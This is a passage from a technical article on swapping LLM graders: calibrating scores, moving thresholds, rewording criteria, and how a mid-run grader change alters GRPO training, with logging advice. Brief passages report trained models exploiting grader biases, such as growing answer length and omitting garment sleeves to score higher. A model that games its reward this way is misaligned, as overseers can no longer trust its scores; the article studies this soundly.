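| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of pass/fail verdicts differ | Calibrate on the anchors |

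The order matters because a grader that gives nearly everything a 6 produces no ranking to compare, and its average is not worth correcting. Zhang and Yang recommend using both resolution tests, since the gap alone is unreliable near its cut-off. Mistral Small 3.2, the grader whose scores collapsed, had a gap of 0.24 SD, but when they resampled the anchors, the gap fell below the 0.30 cut-off only about half the time. Its share of identical scores, 93%, clearly showed the collapse.

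To compare rankings, they use Kendall's *τ*, the share of pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. On the wider pool of proposals, *τ* was 0.61 between Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, and 0.70 and 0.68 on reruns of the two versions. For Gemma, it was 0.51 between versions and 0.70 and 0.82 on reruns. Agreement was lower between versions than on reruns in both cases, so the rule, taken literally, would require rescoring for both upgrades. Yet Zhang and Yang describe the Qwen upgrade as mainly an origin change and list it among the cases where calibration helps. The test has no minimum size for a change in ranking, so an operator has to decide how much reordering matters.

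The cut-offs are a proposal. Zhang and Yang chose them by convention and wrote them down as a formal rule only after seeing data from the three open-weight upgrades. They then tested other values for the 10% limit and found that anything between 2% and 12% led to the best available action on all three. They note that three upgrades are enough to show that the exact number isn't critical, but not that the rule will work elsewhere.

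### Two later pairs of hosted models

For a more independent test, Zhang and Yang fixed the cut-offs for the clean–flawed gap and for changed verdicts before auditing two new pairs of API models. They ran three passes per version, or 288 calls per pair.

| | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between clean and flawed anchors | 3.52 to 3.11 SD | 1.78 to 2.12 SD |
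| Anchors whose verdict changed | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Action under the rule | Calibrate | Calibrate |

Neither grader had lost resolution, and in both cases enough verdicts had changed to call for calibration. Zhang and Yang then tested calibration for the GPT pair on 220 other proposals. Converting the old scores with a curve they had fitted on the anchors cut the share of verdicts that differed from GPT-5.5's from 32.7% to 19.1%. They made that comparison after seeing the main results. Nobody has tested calibration for the DeepSeek pair.

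The GPT result is less secure than it looks. Six of the 48 anchors changed verdict. If only four had changed, the share would have been 8.3%, too low to trigger any action. Smaller subsets of the anchors gave the same decision only about 70% of the time, and Zhang and Yang advise checking a larger sample when a result is near a cut-off. The frozen rule also left out the ranking question. On the anchors, *τ* between the two GPT versions was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for reruns, so the full three-question audit would have required rescoring.

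### Calibrating on human-scored outputs

Calibration can also use human scores as its target. The simplest method takes the average difference between the grader and the human scores on the anchors and subtracts it from every new score. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this on twelve essay graders and measured the error on 400 held-out essays.

| Correction | Human-scored essays | Average error, out of 1,000 points |
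|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match percentiles | 100 | 178 |

The error here is the root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses. Ten essays provided most of the gain. Percentile matching, which gives each grader score the human score of the same rank, did worse than the simpler methods because 100 essays are too few to fit a whole curve.

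Calibration stops helping at around 155 points because it removes only one part of the error. The squared error equals the squared average bias plus the squared scatter around that bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error of 243 points and scored 189 below the human average, so its scatter was

√(243² − 189²) ≈ 153 points.

Subtracting a constant can remove the 189 but not the 153, which comes from essays that the grader and the human markers rank differently. Averaging several calls doesn't remove the 153 either. Yang and colleagues took majority votes from repeated calls to the smallest Qwen3 model. Its accuracy on the LLMBar comparisons rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

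How much calibration helps depends on which mistakes matter. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 for Amazon Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap graders. Without calibration, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human scores. After calibration on 100 essays, wrongful fails fell to 10% and wrongful passes rose to 16%. Total wrong verdicts fell from 57% to 26% of essays, which is still too high for a grader that decides alone.

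Suppose a wrongful pass is *c* times as bad as a wrongful fail. For every 100 essays, the weighted errors total 56 + *c* for the uncalibrated grader and 10 + 16*c* for the calibrated one, so calibration is better when *c* is below about 3.1. A school that mainly wants to avoid failing good students would do better to calibrate. A platform that considers letting one dangerous post through ten times as bad as blocking one harmless post would have been better off with the harsh, uncalibrated grader, or with a threshold between the two.

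The size of the correction also depends on the task and can vary with the quality of the output. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, the same graders' scores for the same essays shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 SD. On two of four sets of English essays, graders scored weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low, while one set showed no such pattern and another showed the reverse. The operator should therefore fit the correction with the live rubric, on anchors close to the threshold.

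### Why one correction curve cannot restore the ranks

Any reasonable correction curve is increasing, so it keeps outputs in the same order. It can move the pass mark up or down the ranking, but it can't undo the changes in order described earlier.

Zhang and Yang's GPT test shows the limit of calibration. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed on 27.3% of the top-scoring selection. Calibration did not change that figure, because the curve kept the proposals in the same order.

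The same limit appears in the scores of individual proposals. A straight-line conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how far proposals' scores moved for Qwen, and only about 3% for Gemma. Noise explains less of the remaining variation for Gemma, because a second pass produced much the same differences between versions (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.25 for Qwen). Most of Gemma's remaining variation was therefore a real change in how the new version scores particular proposals.

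Calibration can increase error. Zhang and Yang fitted several conversions on 40 anchors and used them to predict the new version's scores on the wider pool. For Gemma, the unconverted old scores were off by 1.01 points on average. Adding a constant raised the average error to 1.20, and a flexible rising curve raised it to 1.37. The new Gemma is stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so a constant that reduces the error for one group increases it for the other. For Qwen, the best conversion reduced the average error only from 0.83 to 0.81. An operator should test the correction on labelled outputs that were not used to fit it, and drop it if the raw scores are more accurate.

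### Where to put the threshold

In the essay audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored essays 56 points below the human average and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 below, a shift of −133. Suppose the pass mark is 600 and, for simplicity, that each grader's score is always the human score minus 56 or 189 points, respectively. Four invented essays would then score as follows.

| Essay | Human score | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
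|---|---|---|---|
| A | 580 | 524 | 391 |
| B | 640 | 584 | 451 |
| C | 700 | 644 | 511 |
| D | 800 | 744 | 611 |

The operator can keep the threshold at 600, lower it by 133 to hold the pass rate, or lower it by 189 to match the human markers. In the audit, 133 points equals 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, so one standard deviation is about 180 points. The last column applies that figure to 1,000 essays and assumes human scores follow a bell curve centred on 600.

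| Grader and threshold | Essays that pass | Passes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human markers, 600 | B, C, D | 500 |
| Sonnet 4.5, 600 | C, D | 378 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 600 (threshold kept) | D | 147 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 467 (pass rate held) | C, D | 378 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 411 (set against human labels) | B, C, D | 500 |

Keeping the threshold cuts the number of passes by more than half, even though the rubric is unchanged. Setting the threshold at 467 restores the old verdicts but also preserves the old grader's severity, since a 600 from Sonnet 4.5 corresponded to about 656 from a human marker. A threshold of 411 matches the written pass mark to the human markers' standard, and 122 in every 1,000 essays then pass that would have failed last month.

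In practice, some essays would change from pass to fail and others from fail to pass under any of these thresholds, because the two graders' scores correlate with the human scores at only about 0.5.

An operator can find these thresholds without assuming a constant shift between the two graders' scores. To hold the pass rate steady, the operator has both graders score the same 1,000 recent outputs. If the old grader passes 378 of them, the new threshold is the new grader's 378th highest score. To match human labels, the operator tries each possible threshold on the labelled outputs, counts the wrongful passes and wrongful fails, and picks the threshold whose errors do the least total harm.

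Coarse scales limit how precisely an operator can adjust the threshold. GPT-5.5's average on Zhang and Yang's anchors was 5.25, against 5.96 for GPT-5.4, so a pass mark of 6 would have to drop by about 0.7. If the grader returns whole numbers, the operator can choose only 5 or 6, unless they average several calls per output. A grader that returns only "pass" or "fail" has no threshold to move, so the obvious thing to adjust is the criterion's wording.

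### Rewording the criterion

Software teams routinely rewrite prompts after a model change. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a process in which the team runs its tests on the new model, rewrites the failing prompts using the provider's prompting guide, and repeats until every test passes. A final regression run checks the current workload. The first migration at the company Tursio took a couple of months, and later ones came down to a couple of weeks.

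For a grader, the equivalent would be to reword the criterion until the new model returns the old verdicts. Wording affects verdicts, but an operator can't easily steer the effect. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave graders a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and asked whether the agent had behaved safely. They then reworded the policy. Three annotators had to agree that each harmless rewording kept the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold.

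| Grader | Extra flips, all harmless rewordings | Extra flips, exceptions moved to the front | Flips, strict policy replaced by lenient one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy, without changing them, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that flipped when the grader reran the same prompt. The graders flipped on largely different cases, so wording that suits the old grader may not suit its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, showed no extra flips, so a harmless rewording is unlikely to bring such a grader back to its predecessor's verdicts. Changing the strictness of the policy flipped between a third and two thirds of verdicts in nearly every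 case, almost all from unsafe to safe, but doing so creates a new policy.

Results for one policy don't carry over to another. GPT-5.4 mini was the steadiest of the four smaller graders under the first policy and the least steady under a second. Adding administrative text (version numbers and review notes) to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe", though some of those changes would have happened on a rerun. *JudgeSense* (2026), which covers 25 graders, also reports lower agreement after rewording on all four of its tasks.

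*When Rubrics Backfire* describes natural-looking rubric edits that left benchmark results intact but lowered accuracy in the target domain by up to 27.9%. Ordinary rewording will usually do less damage, because the researchers searched for edits that would cause this drift. But an operator who tries 30 wordings and keeps the one that best reproduces the old verdicts is accidentally running a similar search. The chosen wording may fit the anchors and fail on live outputs, so the final check needs labelled outputs that were not used in the search, from every domain the grader covers.

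Clearer wording can also lead an old and a new grader to agree on a reading that the criterion's writers never intended. Han and Kim had an editor model rewrite the clauses on which five graders disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with expert raters didn't measurably change. When the editor rewrote other clauses instead, agreement among the graders hardly moved. Han and Kim advise using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

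Rewording a criterion is a good fix when the new grader has plainly misunderstood it. For example, the HealthBench criterion that two graders applied in reverse would probably cause less trouble if "met" and "not met" had the same sense as the question. But if the new grader understands the criterion and is just stricter or more lenient than the old one, rewording makes the text worse to reproduce the old grader's verdicts, and the next grader will have to use that worse text.

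### Continuity or correctness

All of these repairs need a target, which can be the old grader's verdicts or human labels. The two can lead to opposite decisions. The move from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised essay scores by 125 points, almost to the human average. Keeping the old pass rate would require raising the threshold from 600 to 725, and would preserve a policy that wrongly failed more than half of all essays.

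Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, moved further from the human average. After a constant correction to each model's scores, however, it is slightly closer to the human scores than Sonnet 4.5, with a scatter of 153 points against 161. A grader can therefore be much harsher than its predecessor and still match human scores at least as well after correction, so the operator should set the new threshold before judging which grader is more accurate.

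The case for keeping the old standard is strongest where people have relied on its verdicts. A consistent standard matters more than an ideal one when a company tracks its chatbot's pass rate over two years, or when a benchmark ranks models from different years. Someone whose post passed in May can reasonably expect a similar post to pass in June. Human labels are also scarce, and inconsistent on borderline cases, so a small labelled set may not show that the new grader is better.

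The case for human labels is that the old grader was only a means of applying the written criterion, so there is no reason to preserve its errors. Gemma 4 reordered many proposals and agreed with the reviewers far better than its predecessor, so an operator who insisted on the old order would lose that improvement. Matching each new grader to the previous one also becomes less accurate over several replacements. If every handover adds an independent error of about 7 points, four handovers add about 14. By then nobody can check the result against the original grader, but human labels on saved outputs are still available.

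The graders can be compared directly on the labelled outputs where their verdicts differ, since exactly one of them matches the human label on each. If the graders are equally good, each should match about half the time. McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used for successive releases, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the graders are equally good. Suppose the graders differ on 30 of 200 labelled outputs. If the new grader is right on 20 of the 30, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. If it is right on 21, the figure is about 4%. Many upgrades will not produce a clear winner on a set of this size. Yang and colleagues found none between adjacent MiniMax releases, even in much larger tests.

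A sensible default is to follow human labels when they clearly favour one reading, and otherwise to keep the old pass rate. Decisions about people's posts, marks or applications need more labelling before the switch, because errors there affect those people as well as the reported results.

### Old scores and the announcement

Scores from the two graders should not be plotted on one trend line without a correction. A group of students whose essays had not changed would appear to drop by 133 points when the grader changed to Sonnet 4.6. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed that false drop on average, and Sunkavalli estimates that 95% of operators who did this would end up within 13 points of the truth. That is accurate enough for group averages, but it doesn't make an individual old score equivalent to a new one, because rescaling can't undo changes in how the graders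 rank essays.

Where individual scores matter, the operator has to rescore the saved outputs. If the budget doesn't cover all of them, Zhang and Yang's simulation on Qwen suggests rescoring some and converting the rest. The top 30% selected from unconverted old scores had an overlap of 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the selection from a full rescore. Converting the old scores with a rising curve raised the overlap to 0.83, and a more elaborate statistical model reached 0.90 to 0.94 with 80 to 150 new grader calls. The elaborate model matched the new grader best, but the simpler curve chose proposals that human reviewers had rated as sounder. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the operator wants to match the new grader or human reviewers.

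None of these studies gives a rule for when to announce a switch, but the enforced policy provides a reasonable one. If the set of passing outputs changes more than it would in a rerun of the old grader, the operator has changed the policy and should say so. Lowering the threshold to 411 in the essay example clearly changes the policy, because 122 more essays in every 1,000 pass. The people affected deserve notice even when the pass rate barely moves, as in the first section's example, where the change of grader accounted for 100 flips in 1,000 outputs. The operator should also announce any rewording that changes what the criterion requires. If a switch's flips stay within the old grader's noise, an entry in the operator's records is enough.

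A notice about a grader change is most useful before the switch, while people can still object. It should give the date, the exact names of both graders, the old and new thresholds, and the expected share of verdicts that will flip in each direction. It should also explain what happens to earlier decisions. If the operator adopts the new grader because the old one wrongly blocked certain posts, the people who wrote them have a good argument for a second review.

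## Training runs that use a hosted grader

An operator who replaces the grader on a platform can rescore saved outputs and correct the recorded results. In training, however, the grader's scores change the model that writes the next outputs. If a provider replaces the grader in the third week of a run, the finished model has learned from two graders, and rescoring its outputs doesn't change what it learned.

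### How scores become updates

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to its training service, describes the basic loop. The software takes a prompt from the training set, has the model write several answers, and sends each to the grader. It then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The software goes through the whole set this way, often several times.

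*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rubric becomes a reward. The grader answers yes or no for each criterion, then software adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the total of the positive points. In one example, the prompt asks for an introduction to reinforcement learning. An answer earns 6 points for explaining the key elements and 3 for a clear structure, and loses 7 for confusing the roles of environment and reward. An answer that meets both positive criteria scores 9/9, or 1. If the grader also finds the confusion, the score is 2/9, or 0.22, so one changed verdict can move the reward by 0.78.

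Zhou and colleagues, like many others, train with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. The method also limits how much a single update can change the model. Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, but four are enough to show the effect of changing the grader.

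### A new grader in the middle of a run

The following cases apply the GRPO formula to invented scores. The model has written answers A, B, C and D to one prompt, and the old grader scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The standard deviation uses a divisor of four, the number of answers.

| Grader | Rewards for A, B, C, D | Group mean | Advantages for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
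| Adds 0.1 to every score | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Swaps the scores of B and C | 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.34, −0.45, 0.45, −1.34 |
| Gives every answer 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Adding 0.1 to every score is an origin change. The mean also rises by 0.1, so subtracting the mean cancels the change and the model receives the same update. The reward curve, which plots the average reward over time, still jumps from 0.5 to 0.6, and someone watching it might think the model had suddenly improved. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages either, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor.

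Swapping B and C is an order change. The reward curve stays flat at 0.5 while the model learns to write more answers like C and fewer like B. If this happens on many prompts, the run moves towards a different standard and the average reward does not show it.

When every answer gets 0.7, the grader no longer distinguishes between them. The standard deviation is zero, and training software usually adds a tiny number to the denominator, so the advantages come out as zero. The model therefore learns nothing from these answers, even though the curve rises by 0.2, more than under the origin change. OpenAI similarly warns that its service won't help if the starting model already scores at the very top or bottom of the scale.

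A grader that barely distinguishes between answers can do more harm than one that gives them all the same score. If the rewards are 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, dividing by the very small standard deviation gives D an advantage of 1.73, larger than A had under the old grader. A difference of 0.01 that may be noise then decides the update. If each answer independently had a 93% chance of getting the same score, as research proposals did under Mistral Small 3.2, all eight answers would tie in 56% of groups. In the other 44%, one or two odd scores would usually decide the update.

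The cancellation also fails when two graders score answers from the same group. If the new grader is 0.3 more lenient and scores only C and D, the rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, and the advantages of B and C reverse just as they do in the swap. This could happen during a gradual rollout, or when a filter sends some answers to a fallback model. At a misrouting rate of 16%, as in the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 fault, about three quarters of groups of eight answers would contain at least one misrouted call, assuming one call per answer.

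The nearest evidence on how misranking outputs affects a trained model comes from noise within a single grader. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model that shows how a garment would look on a person. In one version of the reward, the grader listed the errors in each image and software computed a score from the list. In one group of images, an image missing the garment's long sleeves scored a perfect 1.000 because the grader listed no errors, while an image that showed the sleeves scored 0.874. GRPO then pushed the model towards leaving the sleeves out.

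Training with that reward left the weighted error count almost unchanged on one half of the test (6.03, against 6.02 before training) and raised it on the other half (5.72, against 5.49). When the grader counted errors internally and returned only scores, training reduced the counts to 5.31 and 5.20. The training also rescaled rewards within each group, which removes differences in level between prompts but can't repair a wrong order. The grader in the unsuccessful training was noisy throughout, so the result shows that unreliable ordering can cancel the benefit of training, but not how much harm a single grader change partway through would do.

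### Where an origin change still matters

Adding the same amount to every score has no effect in GRPO only because GRPO compares each answer with its own group. It matters when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. Suppose a team trains a model to imitate every answer that scores at least 0.7, and only answer A passes under the old grader. If the new grader scores every answer 0.1 higher, B passes too, which doubles the training set by adding a weaker answer. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant whose training prompts went through a filter of this kind, in which a language model scored each prompt from 1 to 5.

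A team may also stop the run when the average reward reaches a target, or release the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest score. If the grader becomes more lenient during the run, training stops too early and checkpoints saved after the change look better than they are. Training methods that compare rewards with a running average have a similar problem, because nearly every answer seems better than usual until the average catches up.

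Many runs combine the grader's score with other terms. If the software adds them, a constant shift in the grader's scores still cancels, because every answer in the group shifts by the same amount. A change in spread does not cancel, so if the new grader uses half the range of the old one, every other term counts for twice as much relative to the grader's score.

Multiplication is more sensitive to a grader change. Suppose the reward is the grader's score times the share of correct citations. An answer with a score of 0.8 and half its citations correct gets 0.40, and one with a score of 0.4 and 90% correct gets 0.36. If a grader change raises both scores by 0.2, the rewards become 0.50 and 0.54, so the second answer now ranks higher.

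A reward term that doesn't depend on the hosted grader can also limit the damage from a grader change. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security with a label and an explanation. Half the reward comes from a software check that the label is exactly right, and the other half from GPT-4o's score for the explanation. An answer with the right label gets at least 0.5 and one with the wrong label gets at most 0.5, so no change in GPT-4o can make a wrong label beat a right one. GPT-4o's score still determines the order among answers with the same label.

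A refusal also becomes a fixed number if the software counts it as zero. Suppose the provider tightens a filter and the grader refuses to score A, the best of the four answers. The rewards become 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and A's advantage falls from 1.34 to −1.34. The model then learns to avoid whatever set off the filter, such as a correct description of an overdose, though the criteria haven't changed. Giving A the average of the other three rewards is safer because it makes A's advantage zero. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) does this with answers on which two graders strongly disagree.

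### Why the reward curve proves little

Ikezogwo and colleagues also trained with a rubric reward, in which GPT-5 mini wrote a list of criteria for each pair of images and then marked the result against it. They tracked the share of criteria that the grader marked as failed:

| Part of the run | Share of criteria failed |
|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 5 | 11% |
| Steps 6 to 19 | 14% |
| Around step 40 | 3% |
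| Around step 60 | 15% |
| End of the run | 19% |

The fail rate moved from 14% to 3% and then up to 19%, which could reflect a change in the trained model, the rubrics or the grader. Although the grader was called GPT-5 mini throughout, Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that it judged outputs of similar quality differently at different times. That is possible, but the images were changing too. By the researchers' separate error count, the model being trained was at its best around step 40 and slightly worse by step 60. GPT-5 mini also wrote the criteria, so some of the movement may come from easier or harder rubrics. The serving stack behind GPT-5 mini may have changed too, and the researchers warn that API changes could silently alter rewards.

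Measurements that don't depend on the grader can help show whether a change in scores came from the model or the grader. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit for rubric grading and its use in training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow complex instructions. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.698 in the fifth. The score on 81 held-out prompts also fell, to 0.629 near the end, below its starting value of 0.756. The same grader produced both scores, so the two falls are not independent evidence about the model. But the average answer also grew from 782 tokens in the third pass to 1,452 in the fifth, and its wording became much less varied. These changes clearly show that the model had changed, so damage from late training is a better explanation than a new grader.

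### What repeating a run requires

A training run can be repeated after the provider withdraws its grader if all the grading was finished and saved before training. A preference dataset, for example, is a fixed list of prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one the grader preferred. Training on the saved list doesn't call the grader, so another team can repeat the run years later from the dataset, the starting model and the settings. That team can't extend the dataset in the same way, because a different grader would have to judge the new pairs.

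In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and each answer depends on every earlier update. A rerun with the same random seed may reproduce the first batch, but a small rounding difference can then change one token, which changes the rest of that answer and the next update. The saved verdicts therefore cover almost none of the rerun's answers, and only the grader can judge the rest.

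If the original team logged every answer and its reward, another team can run a more limited check by feeding them to the starting model in the original order and applying the same updates. The result should be close to the original model, apart from accumulated rounding errors. This replay can reveal a mistake in the training code, but it can't show whether the recipe works a second time, because the model generates no new answers.

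DR Tulu used both kinds of training. Shao and colleagues first had GPT-5 write 16,000 examples of searching, reasoning and answering, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate them. They have released their data, so this stage can be repeated after GPT-5 is shut down. It took 136 hours of H100 processor time.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The grader, a dated snapshot named gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14, scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and, at every step, proposed new ones based on the model's latest answers, such as a penalty for copying from sources. The software dropped criteria on which all the answers scored the same and kept those with the widest spread of scores. A different grader would therefore change both the scores and which criteria were kept, and so what the model had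 to satisfy later in the run.

According to OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January 2027. The final DR Tulu run took 27,000 processor hours, or about 70 days on the 16 chips that Shao and colleagues normally used, so anyone repeating it on the same equipment would have had to start by about 5 November 2026. More chips would shorten the run, but it still wouldn't be an exact repeat, because the model searches the live web during training and the search results will have changed. After the shutdown, a team can use the released model, study its data or train a new model with another grader, but it can't repeat the original reinforcement learning through OpenAI's ordinary API.

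### Hosted and open-weight graders in published runs

Other recent projects face similar dates.

| Work | Grader that supplied the rewards | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Ikezogwo and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Shuts down 11 December 2026 |
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | Shuts down 14 January 2027 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Preview model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Open weights |

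Rao and Callison-Burch's choice of a preview model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, is the riskiest for repeatability, since Google shut that model down after 11 days' notice. Their run is small enough to repeat quickly, though, and the grading cost about $12.

Zhou and colleagues trained with an open-weight grader, so another team can still obtain the model that produced the rewards. They may have chosen it partly for its cost, which is the reason they give for using the same grader in one of their larger evaluations. They still relied on hosted models for other parts of the project. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics for writing, instruction following and science, and it also graded the medical evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the writing evaluations. A team could repeat the training next spring from the saved rubrics and get a similar model, but it couldn't score that model with GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's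 ordinary API to check it against the published result. In that result, one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 23.4 to 56.4 on 500 HealthBench questions.

Ikezogwo and colleagues cite repeatability as a reason to use open graders, but leave this to future work. An open-weight grader doesn't necessarily produce a weaker model. Liu and colleagues trained the same model with each of five graders, using identical rubrics, and the resulting HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339. Training with the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score of 0.338, level with the best hosted grader, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini also graded the evaluation, which may have favoured the model trained with it.

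All of these runs kept one named grader, or one fixed pair, throughout, so they can't show how much changing the grader partway through would alter the finished model. The calculations above give only the direction of the effect. A direct test would copy a model in the middle of a run, continue training one copy with the old grader and the other with the new one, and compare them on tests that neither grader scores.

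### What to log

A training log needs the records kept for any other use of a hosted grader, plus enough information to identify the step at which the grader changed and the effect of the change.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact model name requested, model name returned, date and time of each call | Finding the step at which an alias or redirect changed the grader |
| Full grading prompt, with the criteria in force at that step | Separating a new rubric from a new grader |
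| Temperature, reasoning level, length limit, reply format and API version | Running the grader again under the same conditions |
| Raw reply, before software turns it into a number | Telling a low score from an unreadable reply |
| Refusals, errors and retries, with the reward given in their place | Finding filters that pushed the model away from a topic |
| Prompt, answer, reward, group and step number | Recomputing advantages, replaying the run and regrading the answers |
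| Starting model and regular checkpoints | Going back to the last model that only the old grader had shaped |

Storage is rarely a good reason to skip any of this. Rao and Callison-Burch's run made five passes through 321 prompts with eight answers per prompt each time, for about 12,800 answers. With an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt, the grader returned about 95,000 verdicts. At roughly 1,000 tokens each, the answers take up about 50 megabytes. The whole log would stay under a gigabyte even if it repeated the answer beside every verdict.

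Anchors are as useful in training as on a platform, and a training run can supply its own. Before training, the team saves the model's answers to the held-out prompts. The current grader then rescores them at every checkpoint. If their average score or ranking shifts by more than a rerun of the grader would explain, the grader has changed. Each check takes about 600 verdicts for 81 prompts, and ten checks would have added about 6% to the grading in Rao and Callison-Burch's run. Because the saved answers come from the model before training, the team should add some strong answers, or it could miss a change that affects only good ones.

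If the anchors show a pure origin change under GRPO, the team can usually continue, mark the step on the reward curve and correct any fixed thresholds. If they show a change in order or resolution, it is cleaner to return to the last checkpoint before the change and continue with a grader that stays available. A team that can't do this can finish the run and report that it used two graders.

### Regrading with an independent grader

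Researchers can check the result of a training run that can't be repeated by grading the finished model's answers with a grader that wasn't used in training. The model may have learned the training grader's biases instead of the written criteria, and an independent grader can reveal some of this.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran such a check with GPT-5.4 mini and reported the checkpoint from step 25, which scored highest of the ten they monitored.

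| | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, original answers | GPT-5.4 mini, newly written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Trained model | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Gain | +0.039 | +0.023 |
| Perfect scores, out of 81 | 21 to 30 | 25 to 26 |

The gain of 0.039 is probably too high, because the researchers chose the checkpoint and measured its gain on the same 81 prompts. The gain of 0.023 is also positive, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time. It also can't show how much of the original gain depended on Gemini, because the answers changed along with the grader. Grading the original answers with GPT-5.4 mini would separate the two effects and take only about 1,200 verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch also ran IFEval, which uses software instead of a grader model to check whether answers follow instructions. The trained model did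 at least as well on eight of nine types of instruction, though the overall improvement could again be due to chance.

Ikezogwo and colleagues trained with GPT-5 mini and evaluated with GPT-5, a larger model from the same family, so they repeated part of the evaluation with the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B. A lower weighted error count is better.

| Reward used in training | Errors, GPT-5 | Errors, Qwen | Rubric score, GPT-5 | Rubric score, Qwen |
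|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.49 | 7.11 | 0.811 | 0.087 |
| Rubric | 5.53 | 5.91 | 0.850 | 0.106 |
| One overall score | 5.28 | 5.55 | 0.867 | 0.107 |
| Internal error count | 5.20 | 5.38 | 0.883 | 0.110 |

Both graders rank the three trained models in the same order, which supports the paper's main claim, but their scores are not comparable. The starting model's rubric score falls from 0.811 to 0.087, perhaps partly because each grader also writes its own rubric. GPT-5 counted slightly more errors in the model trained with the rubric reward than in the starting model, while Qwen counted clearly fewer, so the two graders give opposite results on whether that training helped. An independent regrade can therefore confirm which of several trained models is best and still leave doubt about how much any of them improved.

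Liu and colleagues had used GPT-4o mini to train some models and to evaluate all of them, so they regraded the saved answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. This avoided the problem of changed answers. The rankings stayed similar, and their own method came first under both graders.

Two language models can also share a bias. Liu and colleagues report that under four of the graders in their study, the average answer grew from about 1,600 characters before training to between 3,000 and 4,700 after it. If the second grader also scores long answers higher, its results will show a gain that human readers might not see. Human labels on a sample of the saved answers, or a test with an answer key, can catch this. Regrading the finished model cannot show whether the training grader changed during the run, so checking for that requires the log and the anchors.

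### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI's fine-tuning service ran this whole loop for its customers, but the company is closing it in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never used fine-tuning. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to create new jobs, including reinforcement fine-tuning jobs.

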